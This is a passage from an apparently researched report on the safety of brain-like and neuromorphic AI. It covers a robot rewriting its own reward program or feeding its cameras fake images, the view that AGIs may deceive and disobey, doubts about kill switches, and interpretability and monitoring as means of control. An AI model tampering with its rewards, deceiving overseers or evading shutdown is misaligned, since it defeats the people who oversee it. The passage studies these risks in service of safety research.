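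A capable AI might also change its own reward system. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for each clean room. It can clean ten rooms, or rewrite its program to report a reward of 1,000 without cleaning any. A robot that maximizes its total future reward rewrites the program. A robot that predicts the result of each plan and judges it by its present goals compares ten clean rooms with none, and starts cleaning. Herd and colleagues consider the second design safer, but it takes far more computation. It also doesn't stop the robot from deceiving itself by, for example, feeding its own cameras pictures of clean rooms.

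Herd and colleagues judged that, for drift alone, a human-like motivation system would be easier to build and safer than fixed goals. But they add that such a system may be more likely to rewrite its own rewards, and they conclude overall that each remedy for one kind of goal change makes other risks worse. In arguing for the human-like design, they also assume that most people would use almost unlimited power well. Mineault and colleagues are more cautious about human nature, pointing out that people wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate, and that even identical twins can lead very different lives. They therefore propose copying only selected features, such as robust perception and the ability to understand what others think. This is close to the partial copying that Bostrom warned about, but they want researchers to isolate and understand each feature before copying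 it.

Even a partial likeness to humans may make an AI easier to understand and control. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that people understand why a bird flies away or a bee stings because they share basic drives with animals, and that an AGI with completely different senses, needs and abilities would be much harder to understand. Minai therefore recommends making AGI more like living creatures, giving it some innate safeguards and teaching it values in stages as its abilities grow. But Minai admits that decades of research have given only limited insight into the minds of rats and chimpanzees, which are far more like humans than any AI is.

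Even then, Minai expects only "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that almost everyone would find acceptable almost all the time. The autonomy and creativity that make an AGI useful also enable it to deceive and disobey. "Almost all the time" may not be good enough for large numbers of AGIs. If a million of them each made 100 decisions a day and 99.99% were acceptable, they would still make 10,000 unacceptable decisions every day.

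None of these authors tested whether human psychology predicts the behaviour of a brain-like AI. Researchers could train two sets of agents to the same level of skill, one with several changing, human-like drives and the other with a single fixed reward. People who knew each agent's drives or reward would then predict how it would act in new situations. More accurate predictions for the human-like agents would support Jilk's argument, especially in situations where an agent could gain by cheating. The result might still not hold for an agent much more capable than the people predicting its behaviour.

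### Whether control requires reading the internal state

Testers can find only the problems they think to look for. Mineault and colleagues argue that evidence from inside an AI can reveal other problems and help explain wrong answers. An AI might give the same wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge, is repeating someone else's mistake or is being deceptive, and each cause needs a different remedy.

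Byrnes supports interpretability research but gives four reasons not to rely on it for brain-like AGI. First, some learned skills may be impossible to describe, such as the many small habits of a charismatic salesperson. Second, the AGI's model of the world would have millions of entries. Third, that model would keep changing as the AGI learned. Fourth, a company that kept pausing its AGI for inspection might lose to a less careful competitor. If each of a million entries took an hour to study, the work would take 500 people a full year, and some of their results would be out of date before they finished.

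These objections apply most strongly to a plan to understand the whole system. A narrower search, such as one for signs of deception, might need only a small part of the internal state, and the investigator could repeat it after each period of learning. Like a behavioural test, it would miss dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

If a network's task is narrow, limits on its actions can work without access to its internal state. Suppose a spiking network steers a small warehouse robot. A separate circuit can cap the robot's speed at one metre per second and cut the motor whenever a person comes within two metres. These limits hold whatever the network has learned, as long as it can't alter the circuit or its sensors. They prevent the robot from hitting someone at high speed, but not from delivering the wrong box.

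Nobody can list in advance all the harmful actions that an AGI could take if it writes software, spends money and talks to people. Minai doubts that monitoring would keep up with such a system and calls kill switches "both counterproductive and futile". But Minai has in mind millions of independent agents moving around the physical world and the internet. An operator has a much better chance of stopping a system that runs in a single data centre. Minai also doubts that anyone could read the internal state of a very large system that keeps learning, and so relies mainly on giving the AGI good values from the start. But without tests or internal evidence, nobody could tell whether that had worked. A developer of brain-like AGI would therefore need a suitable reward function, limits on what the AGI can do, and checks on its behaviour and internal state.

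### How capable neuromorphic systems are in 2026

Neuromorphic systems are still far less capable than the leading conventional models. The best spiking language models, such as SpikingBrain2.0, roughly match the open transformers they are converted from or compared with, but those transformers have only a few billion parameters and are far behind the leading models.

Networks on neuromorphic chips mostly do narrow jobs, such as recognizing gestures or estimating an object's position. Neuron count is a poor guide to ability. Darwin Monkey has room for about 2.6% as many neurons as a human brain, but it hasn't produced anything close to that fraction of a person's general intelligence.

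Exam scores don't settle how close an AI is to AGI. Byrnes argues that even top marks on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many academic subjects, would not show that an AI could carry out a large project over several years, such as founding and growing a company without human help. He expects brain-like AI to surpass humans in 5 to 25 years, but says it could take more or less time. His forecast concerns algorithms researchers have yet to invent, so the current limits of neuromorphic chips are only weak evidence against it.

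Such an algorithm might well run first on graphics processors, as the spiking and brain-inspired language models do now. Investigators could then record every value inside it, which they can't do with a nanowire network or an analog chip. Moving it to neuromorphic hardware later could make it cheaper to run and easier to put into small independent devices, which operators would find harder to inspect and stop.
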